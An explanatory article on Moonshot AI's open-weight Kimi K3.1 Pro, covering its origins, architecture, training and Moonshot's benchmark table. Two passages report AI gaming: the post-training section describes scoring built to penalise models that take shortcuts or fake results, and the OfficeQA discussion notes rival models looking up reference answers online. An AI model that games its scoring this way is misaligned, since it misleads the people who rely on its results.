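# Kimi K3.1 Pro: Moonshot AI's open-weight model of October 2026

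## What was released, by whom, and what came before it

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to answer questions, write prose and code, and carry out tasks on a computer. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released it on 23 October 2026. On 4 November the company published the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough hardware could run or alter the model, subject to Moonshot's licence. Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) that K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, placing fourth overall. No model with public or promised weights scored higher.

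Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, claimed substantial improvements in coding, 3D creation and financial research. It also called the model "3T-class", which some reports turned into a round 3 trillion parameters (the model's individual weights). The actual count is 2.8 trillion, the same as for Kimi K3, the July 2026 model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro. A Chinese business report, 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), warned readers not to take the label as a sign of growth.

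Moonshot launched a second version on the same day, Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed, which it says runs two to three times as fast. Both were immediately available in the company's own products and through its API, which lets other companies' software call a model over the internet. Willison (2026) noted on launch day, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that the model was "not yet open weights" and that Moonshot had only promised to release the weights by 4 November. For twelve days, outsiders could test K3.1 Pro only through Moonshot's service, and the early scores all date from that period.

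Reports of the launch carry two dates because Beijing is eight hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). 虎嗅网 places the release in the early hours of 24 October, Beijing time, and ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) also dates it to Saturday the 24th. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, covered the launch at 18:19 UTC on Friday the 23rd, which was 2:19 on Saturday morning in Beijing. The release of the weights also has two dates. 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜* (2026) announced it at 7:34 a.m. on 5 November, Beijing time, which was 23:34 UTC on 4 November, so Moonshot met its deadline at least by UTC.

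### Moonshot AI and the earlier Kimi models

Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, who had studied together at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Moonshot AI in March 2023. Yang, born in 1992, is the chief executive. He worked at Google Brain and Meta while earning his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, which he completed in 2019, and co-wrote the papers on Transformer-XL and XLNet, two well-known language-model designs. Transformer-XL aimed to let a model draw on longer stretches of text. The selling point of Moonshot's first product, the Kimi chatbot of October 2023, was also length, as it could handle 200,000 Chinese characters in one conversation. Kimi is Yang's English nickname. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album.

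Moonshot, whose backers include Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation above $20 billion, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). By the end of July investors valued it at $35 billion. Its annual recurring revenue (current subscriptions and contracts projected over a year) rose from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion by August, according to 虎嗅网, which cites Bloomberg. Moonshot is preparing to go public in Hong Kong.

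That commercial position helps explain why Moonshot focused on improving ability first with K3.1 Pro. In the week before its launch, two Chinese competitors, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had each released a "Flash" model, which trades some ability for speed and low cost. 虎嗅网 reports that Moonshot is also working on a Flash model and plans a still larger flagship, but doubts that the company has enough chips for both.

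The line of models leading to K3.1 Pro began with Kimi K2, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2025. K2 had 1 trillion parameters, and a day after its release it was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Later updates included K2 Thinking, in November 2025, which added longer chains of reasoning and tool use, and K2.5, in January 2026, which could take in images and video.

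Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had nearly three times K2's parameters and could process 1 million tokens (word-sized pieces of text) at once, up from 128,000 for the first K2. Until then, the largest Chinese models were Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) also gives 16 July as the date, although some reports give the 17th.

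In its July announcement, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI wrote that the model's overall performance still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and listed a "noticeable gap in user experience" among the model's limitations. The launch still pushed down the Hong Kong shares of two Chinese competitors, with Zhipu down 21.9 per cent and MiniMax down 13.8 per cent by midday, Prothom Alo reported. According to Gordon, analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027.

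Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. It nevertheless published the weights on 27 July, as promised, along with a technical report and some of its training software, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro the same way in October, offering paid access first and publishing the weights less than two weeks later.

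### The basic concepts

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each usually a short word or part of a word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, including the user's documents, the conversation so far and the model's own working notes. K3.1 Pro's window of about 1 million tokens holds roughly 700,000 English words, enough for several long novels or a large amount of a company's code.

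Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens of text (15.5 trillion for K2), predicting the next token at each point. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. The model learns a great deal about grammar, facts and programming this way, but it still mainly continues text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and finish tasks.

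Much of post-training today is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Programming suits this method because automatic tests can check whether the model's changes to the code work. Tasks that can't be checked this way, such as writing a sound financial report, need more elaborate scoring. Moonshot did no new pretraining for K3.1 Pro, so any difference in ability between it and K3 has to come from what Moonshot did after pretraining. The company describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3" and says it spent far more computing power on reinforcement learning, across hundreds of fields.

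Both models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives about 104 billion active parameters, the ones used to process any one token. That is under 4 per cent of the 2.8 trillion total. The computer still has to store all the parameters, but it does far less arithmetic per token than the total suggests.

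An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, under whatever licence. People often call such models open-source, though the developer may keep the training data private. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a partner, and customers send it requests. A company can retrain an open-weight model for its own purposes. Gordon gives the example of the American firm Cursor, which used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2. A company can also keep its data in-house, but it must then find the chips and engineers to run the model. Constantin notes that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, which is why Moonshot's decision to cut hacking material from the training of K3.1 Pro drew attention.

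An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a terminal (a window for typed commands) or a web browser. It acts, reads the result and decides what to do next. In one demonstration from its July announcement, Moonshot AI had K3 reproduce a known set of relations in astrophysics. The model went through more than 20 papers, wrote over 3,000 lines of code, tested more than 300 equations of state and found inconsistencies in published formulas, all in about two hours. Moonshot estimates that an experienced researcher would need one to two weeks. Developers pick their best cases for such demonstrations, so this example is weak evidence of how often K3 succeeds at similar work.

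Testers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Two honest testers can report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, because an agent's score also depends on the agent software and on how much reasoning the tester allows. The agent software is the program around the model that gives it tools and feeds back results. Moonshot AI used three such programs in its K3 tests: its own Kimi Code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. K3.1 Pro has three reasoning settings (low, medium and max), and published scores labeled "max" come from the slowest and most expensive one.

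### The rival models and the sources of evidence

Six models appear again and again in comparisons with K3.1 Pro:

- Claude Opus 5.5 is a closed model from the American company Anthropic, and the one that Moonshot came closest to matching on its main coding test.
- Claude Fable 5.1, also closed and also from Anthropic, is a later version of the Fable 5 that K3 trailed in July.
- GPT-6 Astra is a closed model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.
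- Gemini 4 Argon is Google's closed model.
- DeepSeek V4.1-Flash is an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek; the version in most comparisons, V4.1-Flash-1017, takes its number from its release date, 17 October.
- GLM-5.3 comes from Z.ai, the Chinese developer whose shares trade in Hong Kong under the name Zhipu.

The most detailed figures comparing K3.1 Pro with competing models come from Moonshot, which chose the benchmarks, ran many of the tests and took other scores from outside publications. Franzen cautions that agent software and test conditions differ from one entry to the next. Small leads in such a table therefore mean little. Artificial Analysis has no model to sell and tests competing models itself, so its scores are a better basis for ranking them. Those scores still measure performance on set tasks, which may not resemble a given user's work.

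Arena, a company that ranks models based on users' experience, provides a different kind of evidence. Its Agent Arena uses more than 17,500 sessions in which people around the world gave agents long tasks of their own. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, explains that Arena checks the record of each session for signs of how the work went, whereas older rankings of this type have users vote between two answers. It looks for several signs: a user's confirmation that the task is done, praise, complaints, corrections, and failed commands. Arena then estimates how much each model raises or lowers the results relative to the average model. The tasks are more realistic than a benchmark's can be, but the signs are indirect, since a satisfied user may have overlooked a mistake.

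Both Moonshot and Artificial Analysis have tested the model's hacking ability. Moonshot compared the released model with a version it had trained without removing the hacking material. Only Moonshot could make this comparison, because it never published that version. Artificial Analysis ran its own security tests and combines such results in a separate Cyber Index. Now that the weights are public, any laboratory with the hardware can run more tests without Moonshot's permission.

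Outside analysts estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by comparing the dates on which each kind first reached a given score. These estimates quickly go out of date. Until the middle of 2026, Western analysts generally agreed that Chinese models were at least six months behind. Prothom Alo reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had already undermined that consensus before K3 appeared.

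## How Kimi K3.1 Pro was built from Kimi K3

Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps nearly all of the structure of Kimi K3, which Moonshot described in its July technical report and model card. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of 7,168 numbers, and passes through 93 layers. Each layer first applies attention, which adds information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector on its own through a few matrix multiplications. K3 departs from the usual design in both parts, mainly to get more capacity from a given amount of computation.

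### Where the 2.8 trillion parameters are

The feed-forward part of each layer is a mixture of experts in 92 of the 93 layers and one ordinary network in the first. An expert is a small network inside one layer, not a separately trained model, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a close reading of the 47-page report and the accompanying code by the technical blog codepointer. Moonshot AI's model card for K3 lists 896 routed experts per layer, of which each token uses 16, plus two shared experts that every token uses. A small network called the router scores all 896 for each token, and the 16 with the highest scores run.

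Based on the dimensions on the model card, about 98 per cent of the model's parameters are in its routed experts. Each routed expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, that makes 2.72 trillion. Each token uses only 16 of the routed experts in each layer, or about 49 billion parameters in total. Attention, the shared experts and the other parts that every token passes through bring the active total to 104 billion.

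K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or 3.7 per cent, to process each token. Each active parameter requires roughly two arithmetic operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token, not counting the comparisons between tokens that attention requires. A model of the same size that used every parameter would need 5.6 trillion, 27 times as many. K3 still does more than three times as much arithmetic per token as K2, which had 32 billion active parameters, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a rival model, has 49 billion, according to genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

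Moonshot made the experts narrower to limit the computing resources that so many of them would need. K3 compresses each token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the routed experts process it, whereas K2's 384 experts worked at full width. No single chip can hold all the experts, so chips must send data to one another, and halving the width also halves the amount they send.

A large pool of experts is also harder to train. If a few experts score slightly higher early on, they receive more tokens, improve faster and score higher still, while others receive no tokens and learn nothing. To prevent this, DeepSeek-V3's developers added a correction to each expert's score, which they lowered for busy experts and raised for idle ones by a fixed amount after every training step. With nearly a thousand experts, a fixed amount tends to be either so large that the loads swing back and forth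 or so small that they take too long to even out. Moonshot's method, Quantile Balancing, calculates the correction directly. It uses the scores from one batch of tokens to find the correction that would have given each expert its target number of tokens, then applies it in the next step.

### What ordinary attention costs

Attention is where long texts become expensive. From each token's vector, an ordinary attention layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much of the earlier token's value enters the result. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the output for token t is

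oₜ = Σ wₜᵢ vᵢ, with wₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ) / Σ exp(qₜ·kⱼ)

where both sums run over every token up to t. The division, part of a step called softmax, makes the weights add up to one. K3's attention layers each run 96 such calculations, called heads, side by side.

Token 1,000 takes 1,000 comparisons and token 1,000,000 takes a million, so the total grows with the square of the length. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons per head, and one of a million tokens needs about 500 billion. The computer also has to keep the keys and values of the whole text in memory, because any later query may match any earlier key. A layer with K3's dimensions would need 49,152 bytes per token. With 93 such layers, a single conversation filling K3's context window would take about 4.8 terabytes, not counting the model itself.

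### Kimi Delta Attention

In 69 of its 93 layers K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) instead. KDA belongs to a family of methods called linear attention, which leave out the exponential and the division. The weight is then simply qₜ·kᵢ, and the sum can be rearranged:

Σ (qₜ·kᵢ) vᵢ = qₜᵀ (Σ kᵢ vᵢᵀ)

The part in brackets does not involve the query, so the computer can add each token's contribution to one running matrix, S, and discard the token's key and value. In K3 each head's matrix is 128 by 128, and neither its size nor the work per token grows with the length of the text.

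The saving makes recall less exact. The matrix holds 16,384 numbers, too few to keep a million tokens separate. Once the text is longer than 128 tokens, some keys have to overlap, so reading one value also brings in parts of others. Much of KDA's design is meant to limit this interference.

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, traces the first remedy to an earlier method called DeltaNet. DeltaNet treats S as a memory whose error, ½‖Sᵀk − v‖², should be small, meaning that the memory should return approximately v when given k. For each new token it takes one step towards reducing that error, rather than simply adding the new pair. A later version, Gated DeltaNet, also makes the whole matrix fade at a rate that depends on the token. KDA gives each of the 128 rows its own rate. In the order that codepointer found in the published code, the steps for each token are:

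Forget: S′ = Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁

Correct and write: Sₜ = S′ + βₜ kₜ (vₜ − S′ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

Read: oₜ = Sₜᵀ qₜ

Here αₜ is a list of 128 numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each row of the matrix keeps, and βₜ is a single number that sets how strongly the new token overwrites the old memory. The model computes both from the token. Suppose the matrix returns 5 for some key, and a new token arrives with the same key and the value 8. Plain linear attention would add the two and return 13. KDA returns 8 if β is 1, and 6.5 if β is one half. A row that keeps half its contents at each token has lost 99.9 per cent after ten tokens, while one that keeps 99.999 per cent still has about 90 per cent after ten thousand.

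Moonshot first tried KDA in Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model released in October 2025. Moonshot compared KDA with Gated DeltaNet on three artificial tasks: repeating a sequence backwards, recalling the value paired with one of many keys, and keeping track of a stack of items. KDA did at least as well at every sequence length from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and on the first two tasks it reached full accuracy in about a third as many training steps. These results support the choice of 128 separate rates, but the sequences were about 500 times shorter than K3's context window.

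To speed up processing in K3, Moonshot changed the formula for the forgetting rate so that no row can lose more than about 99.3 per cent of its contents in one token. This limit keeps the numbers within a range that the chips' fast matrix units can handle, and it lets the software process tokens in blocks of 16. A million-token text then takes 62,500 sequential steps instead of a million.

KDA also makes it harder for the server to reuse its earlier computation when a programmer sends a follow-up request. With ordinary attention, the server keeps the stored keys and values from the earlier conversation. A KDA matrix changes with every token, and LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains that the server cannot run it backwards to an earlier point. The server has to save copies of the matrix at intervals and restart from the nearest one. Codepointer takes an example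 from Moonshot's report in which a coding request adds 4,000 tokens to a conversation of 400,000. The server processes only the 4,000 new tokens if it has a saved copy, but otherwise it has to process the whole conversation again.

### The 24 layers that reach the whole text

A fixed-size matrix cannot reliably return an exact word from half a million tokens earlier, so K3 keeps 24 global layers, which can look back at every token. Three KDA layers followed by one global layer form a pattern that repeats 23 times, with an extra global layer at the end. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) took this layout from the configuration file released with K3 and found the same pattern in Kimi Linear, a model 58 times smaller.

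The global layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), a DeepSeek design that stores one compressed vector per token instead of separate keys and values for all 96 heads. The keys and values are reconstructed from this vector when the layer runs. Each layer stores 1,152 bytes per token, about 1/43 of what ordinary attention needs. The table calculates the memory one conversation would need under three designs, using codepointer's figures for each kind of layer and assuming 16-bit numbers.

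| Design of the 93 layers | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | Full window (1,048,576) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention throughout | 4.6 GB | 457 GB | 4,793 GB |
| MLA throughout | 0.11 GB | 10.7 GB | 112 GB |
| K3's mix of KDA and MLA | 0.26 GB | 3.0 GB | 29 GB |

Most of the memory saving over ordinary attention comes from MLA, which K2 already used in every layer. KDA cuts the remaining memory use by a factor of up to 3.9. For texts under about 2,900 tokens, K3's mix of the two needs more memory than MLA alone, because the KDA matrices take up their full space from the first token.

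Moonshot also added a gate to the MLA layers, a learned control that can turn down a layer's output. The weights in ordinary attention must add up to one, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and it often goes to the first token of the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, run at up to 128,000 tokens, in which a similar gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. Moonshot's K3 report gives benchmark scores at up to a million tokens but not the first token's share of attention, so it is unclear how well the gate works at that length.

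K3 has no positional encoding, the signal most models add to mark each token's place in the text. Developers often have to rescale that signal when they extend the context window. In K3, the gradual fading of the KDA matrices already carries information about how recent a token is.

Moonshot's most relevant test of the long context window is on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests finding obscure facts on the web. K3 scored 91.2 when the agent software condensed the history after 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 when it left the history intact up to a million tokens. The longer history therefore did K3 little harm, at least on a search task. Both runs used the same layers, so comparing them doesn't show how much KDA contributed and how much the global layers did.

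### Attention Residuals and 4-bit weights

In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes the total on, so late layers cannot easily separate out an early layer's contribution. K3's Attention Residuals replace this total with a weighted one. The model calculates the weights much as attention does, but compares the outputs of earlier layers instead of earlier tokens. According to SGLang's *Kimi K3: Architecture and SGLang Day-0 Support*, K3 limits the overhead by grouping its layers into eight blocks of up to 12 and combining the outputs of whole blocks. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports from Moonshot's paper that Attention Residuals improve results slightly but consistently, with an overhead of about 4 per cent in training and 2 per cent in running the model.

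At least one other developer has also used this combination. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model with KDA in 36 of its 48 layers, full attention in the other 12, and Attention Residuals throughout. Another developer's use of the design is better evidence for it than Moonshot's endorsement, though it comes from a much smaller model.

K3 also stores its weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so groups of neighboring weights share a scale factor that adjusts those values to the right size. Rounding a finished model this coarsely usually makes it somewhat less accurate, so Moonshot used quantization-aware training, which simulated the rounding throughout post-training to let the model adapt to the errors. The vectors that pass between layers use 8 bits per value. The model would take up about 5.6 terabytes at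 16 bits per weight, and the 4-bit format needs slightly more than a quarter of that.

In the abstract of its technical report, Moonshot AI says its changes together improved scaling efficiency 2.5-fold over K2. This means K3's design would need 40% as much training computation as K2 to predict unseen text equally well. Moonshot derived the figure from curves fitted to its own training runs. It attributes the gain to the architecture, data and training methods together, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

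### How Moonshot post-trained K3

K3's post-training had three stages, and K3.1 Pro extends the second, reinforcement learning. Moonshot began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. Moonshot then used reinforcement learning to produce nine versions of the whole model, one for each combination of three fields (general tasks, agent tasks and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. To teach the lower effort levels, it gave each problem a token budget, penalized attempts that exceeded it, and gradually reduced the budget.

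Finally, Moonshot combined the nine versions into one by distillation, training a single "student" model with the nine as its "teachers". The student wrote its own attempts, and the training program compared the probabilities that the student and the relevant teacher assigned to each token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher 0.4, training raised the student's probability. This method corrects the student in situations its own mistakes lead to, which might never occur in the teacher-written text that a student imitates in the simplest kind of distillation.

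For agent tasks, each attempt ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where the model could install programs or break things without affecting anything else. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes while training and evaluating K3. Some attempts took far longer than others, so once a set share had finished, the system paused the rest and resumed them in the next round. Pausing a sandbox took 133 milliseconds and resuming it took 49. This speed mattered for cost because a sandbox can spend up to 98 per cent of its time waiting for the model to produce its next step.

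Moonshot also had to design its scoring on the assumption that the model would find shortcuts, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score. When the task was to write faster code for graphics chips, the scoring penalized attempts that stored earlier inputs for reuse or lowered the numerical precision. Web projects earned nothing if they failed to build or faked the requested result.

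### What changed in K3.1 Pro

In its launch announcement, Moonshot AI calls the added reinforcement learning "joint", meaning that one model trains on many kinds of task together, instead of separate versions each specializing in one area. Moonshot's 2025 paper *Kimi K2* already describes a joint reinforcement learning stage, but the scale is new. It is unclear whether Moonshot also kept K3's final step of merging several specialized versions.

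Moonshot says that to train at this scale it reworked the whole system: the reinforcement learning software, how the model runs on long texts, training efficiency, the sandboxes, the scheduling of attempts, and a shared platform for checking the quality of training tasks. The platform is probably one of the more important changes, because nobody can inspect every task by hand across hundreds of fields, and a faulty test that accepts wrong answers will teach the model to give them. Moonshot says that as a result each addition of computing power brings "stable, predictable returns" and that K3.1 Pro improved in every domain. Checking the claim about returns would require a plot of results against computing power.

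Moonshot also changed the 24 global layers. Raschka compared the two releases and found that K3's model card lists these layers as gated MLA, while K3.1 Pro's lists them as gated DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA). The other 69 layers are KDA layers in both. In K3, each global layer attends to all the preceding text. In K3.1 Pro, a small added component called an indexer first estimates which earlier tokens are relevant, and the layer attends to at most 2,048 of them. The indexer selects again for every token, so a passage left out at one step can be included at the next.

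At the end of a full context window, 2,048 tokens are one in 512 of those available, so the main attention calculation is far smaller. The total saving is less than this because the indexer still has to score all the earlier tokens, although scoring needs much less computation. The model also still has to store all the earlier tokens, since any of them may be selected later. For texts of up to 2,048 tokens, DSA doesn't change which tokens a layer can use. For longer texts, the indexer may fail to select relevant tokens, which the layer then can't use at that step, a risk that K3 did not have.

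This change is compatible with Moonshot's description of K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3. In DeepSeek's models, DSA works on top of MLA and uses the same compressed vectors, so a developer can add it to a finished model without starting again. But the indexer must be trained to identify which tokens matter, and the surrounding layers must be adjusted to work with input from fewer tokens. "Post-trained" therefore covers more here than practice on new tasks. The reduced computation for attention may also have made more of that practice possible, since much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating long attempts.

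### What remains undisclosed, and what the gain implies

Moonshot has published far more about K3's design than about the chips and data used to train it. According to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* (2026), the company has not disclosed the number or type of chips it used for the main pretraining run, how many chip-hours training took, or how many tokens it trained K3 on. The Chinese outlet guesses that Moonshot's resources resemble DeepSeek's, with several thousand chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation but no large installation of the newer GB200 systems. Nvidia, which offers K3 on its platform, notes that the model card omits the pretraining datasets and how they were collected and labeled.

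Without K3's token count, it is difficult to estimate even roughly how much compute its pretraining took. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for K2 and its 15.5 trillion tokens. K3 would have needed about 10²⁵ for the same amount of text, but it may well have used much more. Other developers do publish their token counts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, for example, gives 17.5 trillion for its main stage. K3.1 Pro's post-training compute is even less certain, because Moonshot describes it only as "substantially larger" than K3's, which could mean twice as much or twenty times as much.

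K3.1 Pro still scored much higher than K3, which had launched 99 days earlier. 虎嗅网 reports that the score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index rose from about 44 to about 55. (K3's score of 57.1 in July came from an older version of the index and is not comparable.) More reinforcement learning may not explain all of the gain. Moonshot changed the training tasks, the attention layers and the amount of computation together, and removed hacking material from the training data. Outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed without versions of the model that change one thing at a time.

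On K3's release day, LMSYS reported a 12-hour reinforcement learning run that raised the model's score on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 43.3 to 76.7 per cent, equivalent to going from 13 to 23 correct answers out of 30. The run used LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Much of the gain probably came from learning to work within the limits of the test rather than from learning more mathematics, because the run was short and K3's starting score was surprisingly low for a model of its ability. Some of K3.1 Pro's improvement could likewise come from training that made existing knowledge easier to use in long tasks.

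Moonshot's report on K3 gives a reason for caution about this route. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the report argues that developers of open models had been applying increasingly advanced reinforcement learning to models of around 1 trillion parameters, and would eventually hit a ceiling unless the models also grew. K3.1 Pro does not refute this argument, since its base is nearly three times that size, but it shows that K3 was still well short of its ceiling when Moonshot released it in July.

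## Moonshot's own test results

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's scores on more than two dozen benchmarks, beside those of five rivals, to support its claim that the added training had improved the model in every domain. On launch day, Willison read the table as showing K3.1 Pro about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That is fair as an average, but the gaps on some benchmarks are very large. The percentage scores below are a selection from 问舟's copy of the table, ordered from K3.1 Pro's widest lead over Opus 5.5 to its widest deficit.

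| Test | What the model has to do | K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon | Carry out very long software projects | 51.7 | 46.3 | 45.6 | 42.5 |
| Kimi Code Bench 3.0 (Moonshot's own) | Finish long engineering jobs with tools | 61.2 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 66.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert-level academic questions | 70.0 | 67.7 | 65.6 | 57.2 |
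| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete realistic jobs by typing commands, with limited resources | 65.7 | 66.4 | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| BenchCAD, with tools | Write code that rebuilds a 3D object from pictures of it | 92.7 | 96.2 | 92.6 | 95.9 |
| PostTrainBench | Post-train a small language model | 36.5 | 43.8 | 44.6 | 41.9 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Do scientific computing in a terminal | 38.1 | 63.3 | 40.0 | 68.1 |
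| Program Bench | Rebuild an existing program from scratch | 31.5 | 65.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |

Across 25 of the published rows, K3.1 Pro beats Opus 5.5 on 13 and loses on 11, and the remaining row has no Opus score. It does better against Fable 5.1 (16 wins and 4 losses) and Astra (15 wins, 7 losses and a tie). These counts are a rough guide at best, since Moonshot chose the tests and two of them appear twice in slightly different forms.

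Ten of the 24 comparisons with Opus also show a gap of less than two percentage points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 the gap is 0.7 percentage points, which would be less than one task on a 100-task test. A model that solves two thirds of 100 tasks could easily score five points higher or lower on another 100 of the same difficulty. Moonshot's figures are therefore no good reason to rank either model above the other on this test. Franzen reports that Artificial Analysis ran the test independently and put K3.1 Pro first with 67 per cent.

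K3.1 Pro's two largest losses, by 30 points to Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science and by 33.5 to Opus on Program Bench, are too large to be chance. Those two tests and PostTrainBench are the only ones of the 25 on which all three closed models beat K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's training tasks may have covered everyday software work better than scientific computing. The length of the work is probably not the cause, because K3.1 Pro leads on SWE Marathon, where the projects are also long. Fable 5.1 scored only 40.0 on the science test, so the weakness is not limited to open-weight models. Franzen advises scientific-computing teams to keep testing alternatives.

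Which model leads on Humanity's Last Exam depends on how the tester runs it. In Moonshot's table, K3.1 Pro beats Opus by 70.0 to 67.7 with tools, but Artificial Analysis has Opus ahead by 61 to 52. The most likely reason is that tools let a model look things up and run calculations, so the score reflects search skill as well as knowledge.

DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a smaller and cheaper open-weight model, scored 77.0 on the software-engineering benchmark DeepSWE, ahead of K3.1 Pro at 75.5 and Opus at 74.2. It scored only 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so DeepSWE alone is a poor basis for choosing it over the larger models.

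### How Moonshot assembled the table

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter article about the launch, Maier (2026) found the footnotes more informative than the headline scores. Moonshot ran K3.1 Pro at its maximum reasoning setting, mostly inside Anthropic's agent software, Claude Code. It produced some of the rivals' scores itself and took the rest from public leaderboards and other companies' announcements and system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks).

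This mixture can distort the comparison in either direction. Developers usually choose settings that suit their own models when they publish results, so the scores Moonshot borrowed may favor the rivals. When Moonshot ran a rival's model itself, it had less reason to look for the best settings. Using Claude Code gave K3.1 Pro no obvious advantage, since Anthropic built that program for its own models, but Moonshot could still choose whichever program gave K3.1 Pro the best result.

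The rows whose names end in "AA" are easier to trust because they use Artificial Analysis's versions of the tests, and K3.1 Pro's scores in those rows agree with the ones Artificial Analysis published.

All the columns are labeled "max" for reasoning effort, but each company sets its own maximum, so the models may have used very different amounts of computation. The table also doesn't show how much lower K3.1 Pro scores at its low and medium settings, which many customers will prefer for everyday work.

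The columns for the three closed models are also marked "with fallback". This most likely refers to safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model, such as those in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. When Moonshot AI released K3 in July, it noted that outside results for Fable 5 might include fallback.

Fallback can lower a score, because a weaker model answers some of the questions, or raise it, if the model would otherwise refuse and score nothing. The size of the effect depends on how many tasks trigger the safeguards. It is probably close to zero on chart reading but could matter on tasks that touch on computer security or biology. Opus and Fable still scored slightly higher than K3.1 Pro on BioMysteryBench, a biology test, with 81.9 and 81.6 against 80.6. The score with fallback is the relevant one for customers, because their requests go through the same safeguards,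 but it may understate the best that Anthropic's or OpenAI's model can do without them.

Moonshot's scoring rules also affected two of the results, one of them on OfficeQA Pro v2, which asks questions about scanned financial documents. 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that a model must find the right material, check for figures that conflict between documents and calculate the answer. K3.1 Pro scored 64.4 per cent, Opus 62.2 and Astra 54.4. Moonshot gave a zero to rivals' runs in which the model had looked up the reference answers online. Maier considers the rule reasonable but notes that Moonshot both applied it and stood to benefit from it. K3.1 Pro led Opus by only 2.2 points, so a few zeros could have decided which came first.

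The other was Program Bench, where Moonshot counted each program as a pass or a fail against a threshold it chose itself, instead of reporting the raw score. If the threshold were 95 per cent of a program's tests, a model that passed 90 per cent of the tests on every program would score zero, and one that passed 96 per cent would score 100. Because a threshold can exaggerate a modest difference in this way, Moonshot's choice seems to have made its own model look worse, and K3.1 Pro may be closer to Opus on this test than their scores of 31.5 and 65.0 suggest.

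### Comparisons with K3

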